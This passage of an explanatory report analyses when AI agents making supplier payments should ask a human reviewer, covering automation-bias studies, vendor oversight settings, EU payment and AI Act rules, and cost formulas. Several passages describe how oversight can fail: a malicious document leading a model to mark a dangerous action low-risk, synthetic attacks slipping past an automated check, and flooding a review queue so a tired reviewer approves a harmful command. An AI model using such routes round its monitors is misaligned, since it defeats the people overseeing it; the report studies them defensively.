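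The kind of error affected how many errors participants caught far more than the extra step did. They caught 82% of the figures with altered digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or emissions category. The latter errors most resemble a wrong record choice, because the figure was genuine but belonged to something else. Participants caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. A clerk might likewise notice a misspelled supplier name but miss that Northgate Supply Inc. doesn't do the kind of work on the invoice.

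About 1,200 participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with a less favourable view of AI rejected more correct suggestions but missed fewer errors, and they were more accurate overall. This part of the study wasn't an experiment, so something else about the sceptics could explain their accuracy. Even so, a team that volunteers to pilot an AI agent may be a poor choice to review its work.

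A bonus made no difference. Half the participants could win an extra £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10%, an average of about 7 pence each on top of a basic fee of £1.95. The sum may have been too small to matter, or people may already have been trying their best. The bonus also rewarded overall accuracy, whereas a company could pay reviewers for each seeded error they catch, though it would have to make sure they didn't start rejecting everything. Beck and colleagues report that earlier research on performance pay is mixed.

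The first three suggestions were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the rest, but this had no clear effect on how people judged the next seven. Three examples may be too few to change how much people trust a system. In Fysh and Bindemann's face-matching experiment, people did rely more on the software after a whole round of accurate predictions.

### Experts who receive wrong advice

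Most of these participants had no special knowledge of the task. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half the images they had a 10-second countdown. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for one kind of DNA test.

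In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (7%), an expert who had been right alone was wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29 others, an expert corrected a wrong answer after seeing a correct AI estimate. By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though it brought the experts' estimates closer to the true percentages on average.

The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong to begin with, so experts who were right and then saw a wrong suggestion gave way more often than that. However, some experts would have moved their estimates across the 25% line even without the AI, and how many is unknown because no group did the task twice without it.

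These reversals were no more common under time pressure, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. When they happened, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without, but with so few cases the difference could be chance. There is firmer evidence that the countdown made experts rely more on the AI. On a scale from 0 for ignoring its estimate to 1 for adopting it, they averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without (p = .017). More experienced people relied on it less. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure in real laboratories comes from the number of cases rather than a countdown, as it would for a clerk with a long queue of payments.

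*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience offered much less protection. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms, and 12 of the 40 cases came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced.

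Other studies of experts found little or no automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche count nine studies that found it and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks that suited their work: clinicians considering treatment recommendations, doctors using a breast-screening system, specialists evaluating how easy software is to use, and staff making decisions with faulty risk scores. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. Three of the nine used experts on realistic tasks, and the evidence for bias in those was much weaker.

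Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that a lack of motivation may explain much of the automation bias found in the research. That is plausible, but a count of studies doesn't account for their size, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. It is also hard to attribute the mammogram result to low motivation or an unfamiliar task, since radiologists read mammograms as part of their job.

How well people review may also depend on how easily they can check the answer. A radiologist who doubts a suggestion can look at the image again, but may not be able to settle the question from it. Payments staff might do better if they have the supplier's account number in front of them and time to check it.

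### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who has already reached an answer can compare it with the AI's. Ziadeh and Knoche cite research with eye doctors in which showing the AI's recommendation first made people rely on it more. From that study and two others with clinicians, they conclude that letting people form a view first can lead to better use of AI and more accurate decisions. They also list a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that "cognitive forcing functions" (steps that make people think before they accept an AI's answer) can reduce overreliance. None of these studies involved choosing between similar records.

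The pathology experts had also made their own estimates first, but two weeks before they saw the AI's. In their final estimates, they gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own original one. Deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion is likely to work better if the software saves the reviewer's answer and immediately shows any disagreement.

For the Northgate invoice, a clerk would see the invoice and the three supplier records in no particular order, and choose a record before the software showed the agent's choice. Suppose clerks working this way pick the right supplier 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 invoices, the agent is wrong on 30, and the clerks would disagree with it on at least 27 of those. They would also disagree with it on about 97 of the 970 it got right. A second person would then have to settle about 124 cases at $6 each, for a total of $744.

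If ordinary approval stops 18 of the 30 wrong payments (60%), deciding first would stop nine more and save $4,500 on $2,000 invoices. After paying for the second reviews, the company would still save money if choosing a supplier from scratch added less than about $3.75 to the cost of each first review. This assumes that the second person always finds the right answer and that clerks do as well on the invoices that confuse the agent as on the rest. The clerks probably won't, because similar names can mislead them too.

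## Boundaries set by current products and regulations

Companies that sell tools for building agents publish advice on when an agent should stop and ask a person. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes three tiers in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions on its own. It takes medium-risk actions without approval but notifies an operator. A person must approve any high-risk or irreversible action first. The company that runs the agent decides which actions belong in each tier, and software outside the agent enforces those rules.

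Another AWS guide, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, bases its approval requirements on the type of action. Reading data needs no approval, and a low-risk change to data needs one reviewer. Financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, sometimes from several people. The two guides differ slightly: correcting a customer's phone number is low-risk and easy to undo, so an agent could do it alone under the first guide but would need a reviewer under the second.

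The type of action is a crude boundary for payments, because $20 and $20,000 payments are both financial transactions. AWS suggests also using signals such as how often requests arrive and whether anything looks unusual. It advises companies to use fixed rules for the final classification, because a malicious document could lead a language model to mark a dangerous action as low-risk.

### Confidence thresholds

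HiveMQ, which sells software for connecting industrial machines, uses both the type of action and the agent's confidence to determine when an agent must ask. *Set Human Oversight* describes three "lanes". In the autonomous lane, the agent acts without asking. In the supervised lane, it asks and waits, but may go ahead if nobody replies. The controlled lane is for actions that need explicit approval, such as stopping a production line or deleting records. A new agent executes everything immediately until the company using it chooses stricter settings.

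An action moves to a stricter lane when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold, which is 0.95 for the autonomous lane in HiveMQ's sample settings. If a review costs $6, that threshold is the correct cost boundary only when a mistake costs $120. HiveMQ also allows conditions for individual actions, which a company could use to set a more accurate boundary for each payment.

Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking software Jira, is more sceptical of confidence scores. In *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira*, it advises teams not to count on an agent to judge its own confidence reliably, and to define their own triggers instead, such as missing information, a change above a set size or an action that crosses a policy boundary. That advice fits Huang and colleagues' merchant-matching test, in which similar confidence scores corresponded to different error rates in different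 models.

### When nobody answers

If no one answers an agent's approval request, HiveMQ lets the company choose whether the agent continues as if someone had approved, skips the action for now, or cancels it. By default, the agent continues after five minutes.

HiveMQ's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when a request in the controlled lane times out. In one place, HiveMQ states that the agent never runs a controlled action after a timeout. Elsewhere, it describes "continue" as the default across all lanes and tells users to set controlled actions to "reject". A company should choose "reject" explicitly, then test the setting by leaving a request unanswered.

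Suppose an agent sends 1,000 Northgate invoices for review, 30 of them with the wrong supplier, and the reviewer answers 70% of the requests in time. If the agent pays the unanswered ones anyway, about nine wrong payments go out unreviewed. Rejecting them would stop those nine but delay about 291 genuine payments. On $2,000 invoices, rejecting is cheaper if each delay costs less than about $15. HiveMQ suggests continuing without a reply overnight only when the company can tolerate an unapproved action.

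In Jira, an approval step holds the work until a named person approves or declines it. Waiting for an answer is safer for a payment, but AWS warns that an agent can stall indefinitely if an approval process has no time limit. AWS recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default, which usually means blocking the action.

HiveMQ lets the company using it write the question and the reply buttons. One of HiveMQ's samples begins "I adjusted the threshold" and asks whether the change was appropriate, although the agent is supposed to wait before making it. A reviewer who thinks the change has already happened may see less reason to object.

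### Repeated failures and standing approvals

Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, according to Anthropic. Before that limit, the agent usually responds to a block by trying a safer approach or asking the user.

An agent is unlikely to reach either limit through random false alarms. An earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, if the errors were independent, the chance that any three given actions would all be wrongly blocked would be about 1 in 16 million, and 20 wrong blocks would take about 5,000 actions. A run of blocks more likely means that the agent keeps attempting something risky or that the check keeps wrongly blocking the same kind of action, and either is a good reason to involve a person.

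But the limit counts only the actions the check blocks, so an agent that keeps paying the wrong Northgate with the check's approval will never reach it. Anthropic's testers also missed most of the dangerous commands when using manual approval. A person who has just seen three blocks may be more alert than those testers, but Anthropic's published tests don't measure this or compare these limits with others.

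Some boundaries don't depend on a count. For example, auto mode is designed never to approve sending secrets outside the company, and an organisation can add its own prohibitions. A user who wants to take a prohibited action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

By contrast, a standing approval covers many later actions with one decision. AWS recommends limiting each approval to a specific command, resource or set of details, and excluding higher-risk operations or asking again at intervals. A standing approval to pay one bank account is much narrower than one to pay any supplier, but if the account belongs to the wrong Northgate, each payment repeats the original mistake.

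| Product | Who sets the boundary | What the reviewer sees | If nobody answers | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS guidance | The company running the agent | The action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and earlier steps | A second reviewer, or usually a block | One action, unless a standing approval applies |
| HiveMQ | The company running the agent | A question the company writes, with chosen details | Continue, skip or cancel; "continue" by default | One action |
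| Jira | The team that designs the workflow | The work item and its history | The work stays where it is | One step in the workflow |
| Claude Code after repeated blocks | Anthropic sets the fallback; users and administrators choose the mode | The proposed command | The command doesn't run | Blocks in a row or across a session |

AWS, HiveMQ and Atlassian explain how the settings should work but don't report how many mistakes reviewers stop. Atlassian warns that counting approvals shows only that a person was present.

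Anthropic has published more evidence, mostly about its automated check. The AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had seen some of those attacks, but the check also improved on a separate, unseen set. The 7% covers only attacks, so it doesn't indicate how many payments to the wrong supplier the check would miss.

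### Elections Canada's error tolerance

Elections Canada, which runs the country's federal elections, bases its boundary on an estimated match probability. It updates its register of voters from other government records, so it has to work out whether a person in an incoming file is already on the register. In 1997 it began with commercial software based on Fellegi and Sunter's method. *Decision Rules and Error-Rate Estimation for Record Linkage Using a Probability Model* (Block, 2018) explains why it moved away from that approach.

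The software gave each pair of records a weight and compared it with thresholds. Those thresholds had no meaning outside the software, so adjusting them gave staff only loose control over the error rate. The weights also led the system to accept some pairs that were demonstrably worse than others it rejected.

Under the new rule, the system accepts a pair if its chance of being a wrong link is below one tolerance, and rejects it if its chance of being a true match is below another. (Block's printed formula swaps the names of the two tolerances, but his later error estimates make the intended meaning clear.) The old and new rules are mathematically equivalent if all the probabilities are right. The new rule's advantage is that a manager can understand a tolerance of, say, 2% without knowing how the software works.

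Block estimates the match probability from dates of birth. He first groups pairs whose other details agree to a similar degree, such as those with similar names but different addresses. For a given level of agreement on date of birth, let r be the share of all pairs in the group that show it, p the share of true matches that would, and q the share of non-matches that would by chance. Then

match probability = (1 − q/r) / (1 − q/p).

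For someone born on July 9, 1963, the probability that two records agree on the full date of birth is 98.77% if they belong to the same person (p) and 0.01% if they don't (q). p is below 100% because some recorded dates are wrong. If 1% of the pairs in a group agree on the full date, about a hundredth of those agreements are coincidental, so the match probability is about 99%. If only 0.1% agree, about a tenth are coincidental, and the probability falls to about 90%. With an error tolerance of 2%, the system would accept the agreeing pairs in the first group but not in the second.

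The method assumes that different people share a birth date only by chance. Twins at the same address break that assumption, and they may also have similar names.

In principle, the office could defer pairs that meet neither tolerance and contact the voters. Block considers this unrealistic because time is limited and it would burden voters. Without deferral, the office must drop one tolerance and leave that type of error uncontrolled. The office regards wrong links as more serious, since they can corrupt a voter's record or leave a legitimate voter off the list, while later information often corrects missed links. Clerks still check some partial matches, and the office may accept others for operational reasons even when the probability is low.

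The same probabilities can be used to estimate the total number of errors. If the office accepts 10,000 pairs, each with a match probability of 99%, about 100 should be wrong. In 2018 Block still planned to test whether such estimates were believable, so his paper explains the method but does not show that it reduced mistakes.

### Payment limits tied to fraud rates

EU payment law sets a boundary that depends on the payment amount and a measured error rate. Before an online payment, the payer must normally pass strong customer authentication, which requires at least two of three kinds of evidence: something the payer knows, such as a password; something the payer has, such as a phone; and a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. The payer sees the amount and the recipient, and the authentication code works only for that payment.

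*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a payment provider with a low enough fraud rate skip this check for low-risk payments.

| Maximum payment | Highest fraud rate allowed for online card payments | Highest fraud rate allowed for online credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |

A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.05% can therefore use the exemption for payments of up to €250. At 0.08%, the limit is €100. The European Banking Authority (EBA) explains that each provider relies on its own fraud rate, regardless of the rates of other providers in the transaction.

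Besides keeping its fraud rate low, the provider must score each payment for risk and look for warning signs, such as unusual spending or malware. These checks are like the match probability for a single invoice, while the fraud rate is like the agent's track record.

The limits for credit transfers partly follow the cost-boundary formula, in which halving the chance of a mistake doubles the amount the agent can handle alone. Halving the allowed fraud rate from 0.01% to 0.005% doubles the limit from €250 to €500. For cards, the same increase requires cutting the rate to a sixth, so the rule is much stricter than the formula for large card payments.

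The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all remote payments of that type over 90 days, including payments that went through authentication. Money that the provider later recovers still counts as fraud. The combined rate can hide a high fraud rate among payments that skip authentication. If a fifth of a provider's card payments by value skip authentication and have a fraud rate of 0.2%, while the rest have a rate of 0.025%, the overall rate is 0.06% and the provider still qualifies for the €250 limit. EU providers must record fraud separately for the two groups, but the limit depends on the combined rate. A company that copied this rule should measure its agent's error rate separately for payments that nobody reviewed.

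A provider must tell regulators immediately if its fraud rate exceeds the allowed level. It loses the exemption for that range of payments after two consecutive quarters above the level, and can use it again after one quarter back within it. Auditors check the method and figures at least once a year. Two quarters would be a long time to wait with an AI agent, because replacing its model could change its error rate in a day.

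### Limits on a running total

The fraud-rate exemption limits the size of each payment, while other exemptions in the same regulation also limit a series of payments. A provider can skip authentication for an online payment of up to €30 if the payer's earlier payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. For a contactless payment, the limit is €50, and the earlier payments must total no more than €150 or number no more than five.

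A running total would also help with repeated record choices. If Northgate sends ten $700 invoices, each is below the $800 boundary for a match probability of 0.97. But the agent will probably choose the same supplier record every time, so one $6 question could settle all ten. If the agent chooses the wrong record and nobody notices, the company loses $1,750, which is an expected loss of $52.50 at a 3% chance of error.

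The regulation also allows a form of standing approval. A payer can authenticate once to put a recipient on a trusted list, and the provider can then skip the check for payments to that recipient.

### What payment authentication can't catch

Authentication confirms who is paying and what they agreed to, but not that they chose the right recipient. An employee who mistakenly approves a payment to Northgate of Ohio can pass every check.

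A joint study by the EBA and the European Central Bank (EBA, 2025) reports that strong authentication remains effective against the fraud it was designed to stop. But fraudsters increasingly manipulate people into making payments themselves, and total payment fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. Mondaq's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* adds that fraudsters may be exploiting the exemptions. None of this tests whether €100, €250 and €500 are the best limits, since providers don't choose at random which payments to exempt.

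The table still applied in early December 2026, but the EU was close to replacing the law behind it. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that on October 29 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation by 27 votes to 0. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee approved the text on December 1 and that a final vote was due on December 14. The regulation would generally apply 21 months after it enters into force.

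Zammit and Savona explain that the agreed text keeps an exemption based on transaction risk. In *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, Sartor and Orban (2026) write that new technical standards, including the criteria for exemptions, are due 12 months after the regulation enters into force. The amounts and fraud rates in the table could therefore change.

Customers will also be able to set their own limit for each payment or for a period, and their bank won't be able to change it. If a customer raises the limit by app or phone, the increase will take effect after four hours by default. This delay gives someone time to notice a scam, and a company could delay changes to an agent's payment limit in the same way.

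The new rules will also require banks to check whether the recipient's name matches the account number on every credit transfer. Banks in the euro area already do this for euro transfers. The check could catch an agent that combines the name on the invoice with another supplier's account number, but it won't catch one that takes both the name and number from the wrong Northgate record, because those details match.

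Who bears the loss also matters, because a provider that doesn't pay for wrong transfers has less reason to prevent them. On December 2, 2026, US House lawmakers questioned witnesses about who should pay when an AI agent exceeds its authority. The payments company FIS told them to look to existing payment rules, according to PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026).

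### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. They must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output and stop the system safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely on the system too much.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that compliance with this requirement is hard to test. A company can show that it has warned its reviewers about automation bias, but a warning may not change what they do, as Fysh and Bindemann found with face-matching software. Deliberately planting errors for reviewers to catch would test their behaviour more directly.

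The law is stricter about certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately verify and confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The recital quoted by Mishcon de Reya explains that this is because an incorrect match can have serious consequences.

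*EU AI Act human oversight* interprets "separately" as requiring two independent confirmations, so it isn't enough for one person to check and another to countersign. A second signature alone offers limited protection, as the Citigroup error showed. Requiring both people to agree should reduce wrong links, but it will also increase missed links, because either person can reject a correct match.

According to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, the two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. These include some of the settings in which a wrong identification could do the most harm.

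These requirements aren't yet in effect. The EU planned to apply them from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on July 27 postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk systems built into regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement partly to delays in preparing the technical standards companies need in order to comply.

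## Designing a boundary when reviewers make mistakes

The $800 boundary for a choice with a match probability of 0.97 assumes that the reviewer stops every wrong payment. Real reviewers miss some wrong payments and reject some correct ones. Both mistakes make a review less valuable, which affects when an agent should ask for one and what kind of check it should request.

### Adding the catch rate to the formula

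If the agent acts alone, the company loses (1 − p) × error cost on average. A reviewer with a catch rate of 50% prevents only half of that loss. The company still pays for every review, and it pays again when the reviewer rejects a right choice, because someone has to phone the supplier or the payment goes out late. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

(1 − p) × catch rate × error cost > review cost + p × wrongful rejection rate × rejection cost.

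If the reviewer never rejects a right choice, the last term disappears and the boundary is

error cost = review cost / ((1 − p) × catch rate).

With a $6 review, a match probability of 0.97 and a loss of 25% on each wrong payment, the boundary moves as follows.

| Catch rate | Payment at the boundary |
|---|---|
| 100% | $800 |
| 75% | $1,070 |
| 50% | $1,600 |
| 25% | $3,200 |
| 13.6% | $5,900 |

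The last row is only an illustration. It uses the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, who were reviewing dangerous commands and not suppliers.

Wrongful rejections raise the boundary further. If the reviewer rejects 5% of right choices and each rejection costs $20, the average cost of a review rises by 97 cents, and the boundary at a 50% catch rate rises from $1,600 to about $1,860.

A better approval screen can lower the boundary even if it makes people reject more payments. If each wrongful rejection costs $20, the rates measured by Hossain and colleagues imply a boundary of about $2,260 for their plainest screen and $1,540 for their most informative one, although real payments would include far fewer mistakes than their test did. Unless noted, the examples below leave out wrongful rejections.

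### Stronger checks for larger payments

A worse reviewer should see fewer payments because each review prevents less loss, which raises the boundary. Raising the boundary does not protect the payments above it. On a $20,000 invoice, a 3% chance of losing $5,000 is an expected loss of $150. A $6 review with a 13.6% catch rate reduces that to about $130. The review saves more than it costs, but most of the expected loss remains.

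Suppose the company can also phone the supplier, using a number from the original contract. Assume the call costs $30 and catches 95% of wrong choices. For the $20,000 invoice, the expected loss after the call is $7.50, so the total cost is $37.50, compared with $81 for an ordinary review that catches half of the mistakes.

| Ordinary reviewer's catch rate | Agent pays alone | Ordinary review | Phone call |
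|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Up to $800 | Above $800 | Never |
| 50% | Up to $1,600 | $1,600 to $7,100 | Above $7,100 |
| 13.6% | Up to $4,200 | Never | Above $4,200 |

At a 13.6% catch rate, the ordinary review is never the best option, because it costs a fifth as much as the call but catches only a seventh as many mistakes. At these prices, it is worth using only if its catch rate is above 19%. A company that measures a lower rate should fix the review or drop it, since raising the payment limit would only reduce the number of poor reviews.

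Adding a second reviewer may help less than it seems to, because two people who look at the same three similar names will often make the same mistake. If each caught half of the mistakes independently, together they would catch 75%, but shared mistakes lower that figure. A phone call uses information that isn't in the supplier file, so it can catch mistakes that both reviewers would miss.

### Reviewers who decide afresh

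A reviewer can also ignore the agent's choice and pick a supplier from scratch. The catch rate doesn't describe this arrangement well, because the reviewer's answer replaces the agent's even when the agent was right.

Shaikh works out the rule for a small language model that can hand a task to a larger one. The small model keeps a running estimate of its chance of success, which it updates by Bayes' rule as it writes its answer. Let b be that estimate, q the chance that the larger model would be right, γ the cost of handing over and L the loss from a wrong answer. Once the small model has finished, keeping its answer costs (1 − b) × L on average, and handing over costs γ + (1 − q) × L. It should hand over when

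b < q − γ / L.

For the $2,000 Northgate invoice, γ/L is 6/500, or 0.012. If a clerk working from scratch picks the right supplier 99% of the time, the threshold is 0.978, and an agent at 0.97 should hand the decision to the clerk. If the clerk is right 98% of the time, the threshold is 0.968, and the agent should pay. A clerk who is less accurate than the agent should never replace its answer, however large the payment.

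The two arrangements differ most in the cost of disagreeing with a right choice. Suppose the clerk finds the right supplier for 60% of the invoices that the agent gets wrong and 99% of those it gets right, which makes the clerk right 97.8% of the time overall. If the clerk's answer is final, every wrong disagreement sends money to the wrong supplier, and asking is worthwhile only for amounts above about $2,900. If a disagreement instead triggers a further $20 check that always finds the right answer, asking is worthwhile above about $1,460. The company should therefore investigate disagreements rather than automatically accept the clerk's answer.

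Shaikh first tested the method in a simulation where the small model was right 60% of the time and the larger one 90%. The best policy handed over 40% of the tasks to the larger model and got 96.0% of all tasks right. Shaikh points out that it beat the larger model alone only because the simulation made that model equally good at easy and hard tasks. In another simulation, some of the small model's failures showed the same signs of confidence as its successes. When 30% of the failures did, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the small model handed over 37% of the tasks instead of 47%, even though its confidence had become less reliable.

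The test on real models used 257 short programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3% and the larger one 80.9%. To reach 75% accuracy, handing over to the larger model partway through an answer took 30.2% less computation than waiting for the small model to finish. The test used a single fixed threshold chosen to suit the data, so it doesn't show how well the full method works. No person took part in either test, so they support the arithmetic but provide little evidence about clerks.

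A second opinion may be less reliable on the cases that prompt it than on cases overall. In the programming test, the larger model failed 19% of all the tasks, but 44% of those the small model had failed (43 of 97). A clerk who is right on 98% of ordinary invoices may also do much worse on the ones that confuse the agent. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying company agents, adds that the reviewers' success rate can change when the threshold does, because a different threshold sends them different cases. A company should therefore measure q on the cases its agent escalates, and measure it again after moving the boundary.

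### Limits on running totals

Suppose the agent links Northgate's regular orders to the wrong record and makes 200 payments of $700. Every payment is below $800, but $140,000 goes to the wrong supplier and the company loses $35,000. With a 3% chance that the record is wrong, the expected loss is $1,050.

The boundary should therefore apply to the total that depends on a choice. If the ordinary reviewer catches half of the mistakes, the agent can pay up to $1,600 in total to a newly chosen record before it asks. With $700 payments, it would ask before the third. If the reviewer approves, the agent should keep adding to the same total, because someone who has missed the wrong record once may well miss it again. It should require a phone call before the total passes $7,100, so it could make at most ten payments before the call. If the call reveals the mistake, the loss would be $1,750 instead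 of $35,000.

If the company knows a long series of payments is coming, it should check the record before the first one. The European Commission's payment rules take this approach to recurring payments of the same amount to the same recipient. The payer must authenticate when creating, changing or first starting the series, and the provider can skip authentication for later payments. When a payer approves a batch, the authentication code covers the batch's total amount and the named recipients.

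Checking early also saves work in other long tasks. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated the best points for a person to confirm an agent's progress. They weighed the time each check takes against the time needed to find the first error and redo everything after it. In their experiment with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time with checks along the way than with a single check at the end. The calculation assumes that people recognise an error when they look at it, but participants in the team's earlier pilot study failed to identify the error in 5 of 40 runs.

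A limit on the total also helps when someone splits a payment. A $5,000 purchase can become seven payments of about $714, either through an innocent instalment plan or because a fraudster knows the limit for a single payment. The company should add up payments by purchase order, by supplier record and by destination bank account, since a fraudster could set up two supplier records that share an account. A limit on the number of payments is weaker, because five payments of $799 come to almost $4,000.

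Some mistakes affect many suppliers at once. For example, a faulty import might shift every bank account down one row in the supplier file. Suppose the agent makes 500 unreviewed payments a day, averaging $400, and the company loses an average of $100 on each wrong payment. If 3% of payments go wrong for unrelated reasons, the company loses about $1,500 on a typical day. If a shared fault instead makes every payment wrong on 3% of days, the average daily loss is the same, but the company loses $50,000 on a bad day. Limits on each record wouldn't prevent this. A cap of $40,000 on all unreviewed payments between audits would limit the loss to $10,000, provided the audit notices the fault.

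Hossain and colleagues tested software that tracks a different kind of accumulation, in which several harmless-looking steps add up to something the user has forbidden. The software recorded where the contents of each file came from. It detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 without its record of those steps. When it could also block suspicious actions without asking anyone, one small agent carried out forbidden actions in 6 of 120 attack runs, down from 52, and completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. Software can track totals even more easily, so a company shouldn't rely on a reviewer to remember them.

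### Reviewer time and attention

The formula treats each review separately, but reviewers have a limited number of hours. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses this limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time each one needs for a proper review and C is the time available. If a proper review takes six minutes, someone with six hours a day can review 60 items. If the agent sends 100, each gets 3.6 minutes. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners with less time per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

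More reviews can therefore make the company worse off. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of wrong choices when checking 50 invoices a day and 40% when checking 100. If every invoice is for $2,000 and 3% of the choices are wrong, 50 reviews prevent $450 in losses and cost $300. A hundred reviews prevent $600 in losses and cost $600, so doubling the number of reviews reduces the net benefit from $150 to zero.

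In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this problem with 125 commands that an agent might run, many of them deliberately hard to judge. An automated check passed some commands and sent the riskiest to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, then its reliability fell by two percentage points with each extra review, to a minimum of 20%.

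| Reviews before tiring | Best share to escalate | Dangerous commands missed at that share | Missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and the result that escalating everything is worse follows largely from that assumption. The simulation shows that the best number of escalations depends on how quickly reviewers tire, a rate that a company can measure.

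A fraudster could also attack the system by filling the queue with harmless requests, so that a tired reviewer approves the harmful one. When the automated check escalated 88% of harmless commands, an attacker who sent 50 of them succeeded 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack didn't work until the attacker had sent about 100.

Some evidence from real work suggests that reviewers become more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. They also took longer to respond, possibly because they had a larger backlog. The agents' code may also have improved.

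*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum review load for each person. It suggests tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on them, how often reviewers override the agent and how many planted errors they catch. When the load exceeds the limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. It could also raise the boundary for a while, but should count the extra expected losses as a cost of having too few reviewers.

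### Auditing payments below the boundary

Nobody reviews the payments below the boundary, so the company needs another way to check the agent's match probabilities, such as auditing a sample. *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, by researchers at NHS England and several universities, offers a method for deciding which record matches people should check.

The method divides pairs of records into ten bands by match probability, then into smaller groups by which details agree, by gender and by how ambiguous the record is. It measures ambiguity in two ways. Matchability is the probability that the right record is anywhere in the candidate list. Perplexity is roughly the number of plausible candidates, assuming that one of them is right. To calculate it, divide each candidate's probability by the matchability to get p*, then take

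perplexity = exp(−Σ p* × ln p*).

If the three Northgates each have a probability of 0.33 and "none of these" has 0.01, matchability is 0.99 and perplexity is 3. The right supplier is almost certainly on the list, but the agent can't tell which one. If one Northgate has a probability of 0.60 and "none of these" has 0.40, matchability is 0.60 and perplexity is 1. There is only one plausible candidate, and it may well be wrong. An auditor would compare account numbers in the first case and search for a missing supplier in the second.

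The company next chooses how precisely it wants to know the error rate in each group. For a group of N items with an expected rate r and a margin of error w, the number to check is

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) × N / (1.96² × r(1 − r) + w² × (N − 1)).

For 1,000 payments with an expected error rate of 3% and a margin of two percentage points, the method requires 219 checks. If all the groups together require more checks than the staff can handle, the method widens every margin by the same factor. It uses narrower margins for high match probabilities and for ambiguous records.

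The researchers tried two versions on about 478,000 pairs of historical records with known answers, checking 23% of the pairs in one and 7% in the other. In the three highest bands, both versions estimated the share of true matches to within about 1.2 percentage points. In the fifth band, the average error was 11.4 points with the larger sample and 23.3 with the smaller one. For all pairs together, the estimates were off by 4.2 points with the larger sample and 9.3 with the smaller one.

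Those overall errors are surprisingly large, because a simple random sample of the same size as the 7% version, about 34,000 pairs, would typically miss the true rate by only about 0.2 points. The errors were also almost identical in all five runs, which suggests bias in the estimates rather than chance in the sampling. A company could use the method to find where mistakes are concentrated, but it should take a separate simple random sample to estimate its overall error rate.

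The same data show why audits are necessary. The linking software gave the pairs in one band an average match probability of 15%, but 72.5% of them were true matches.

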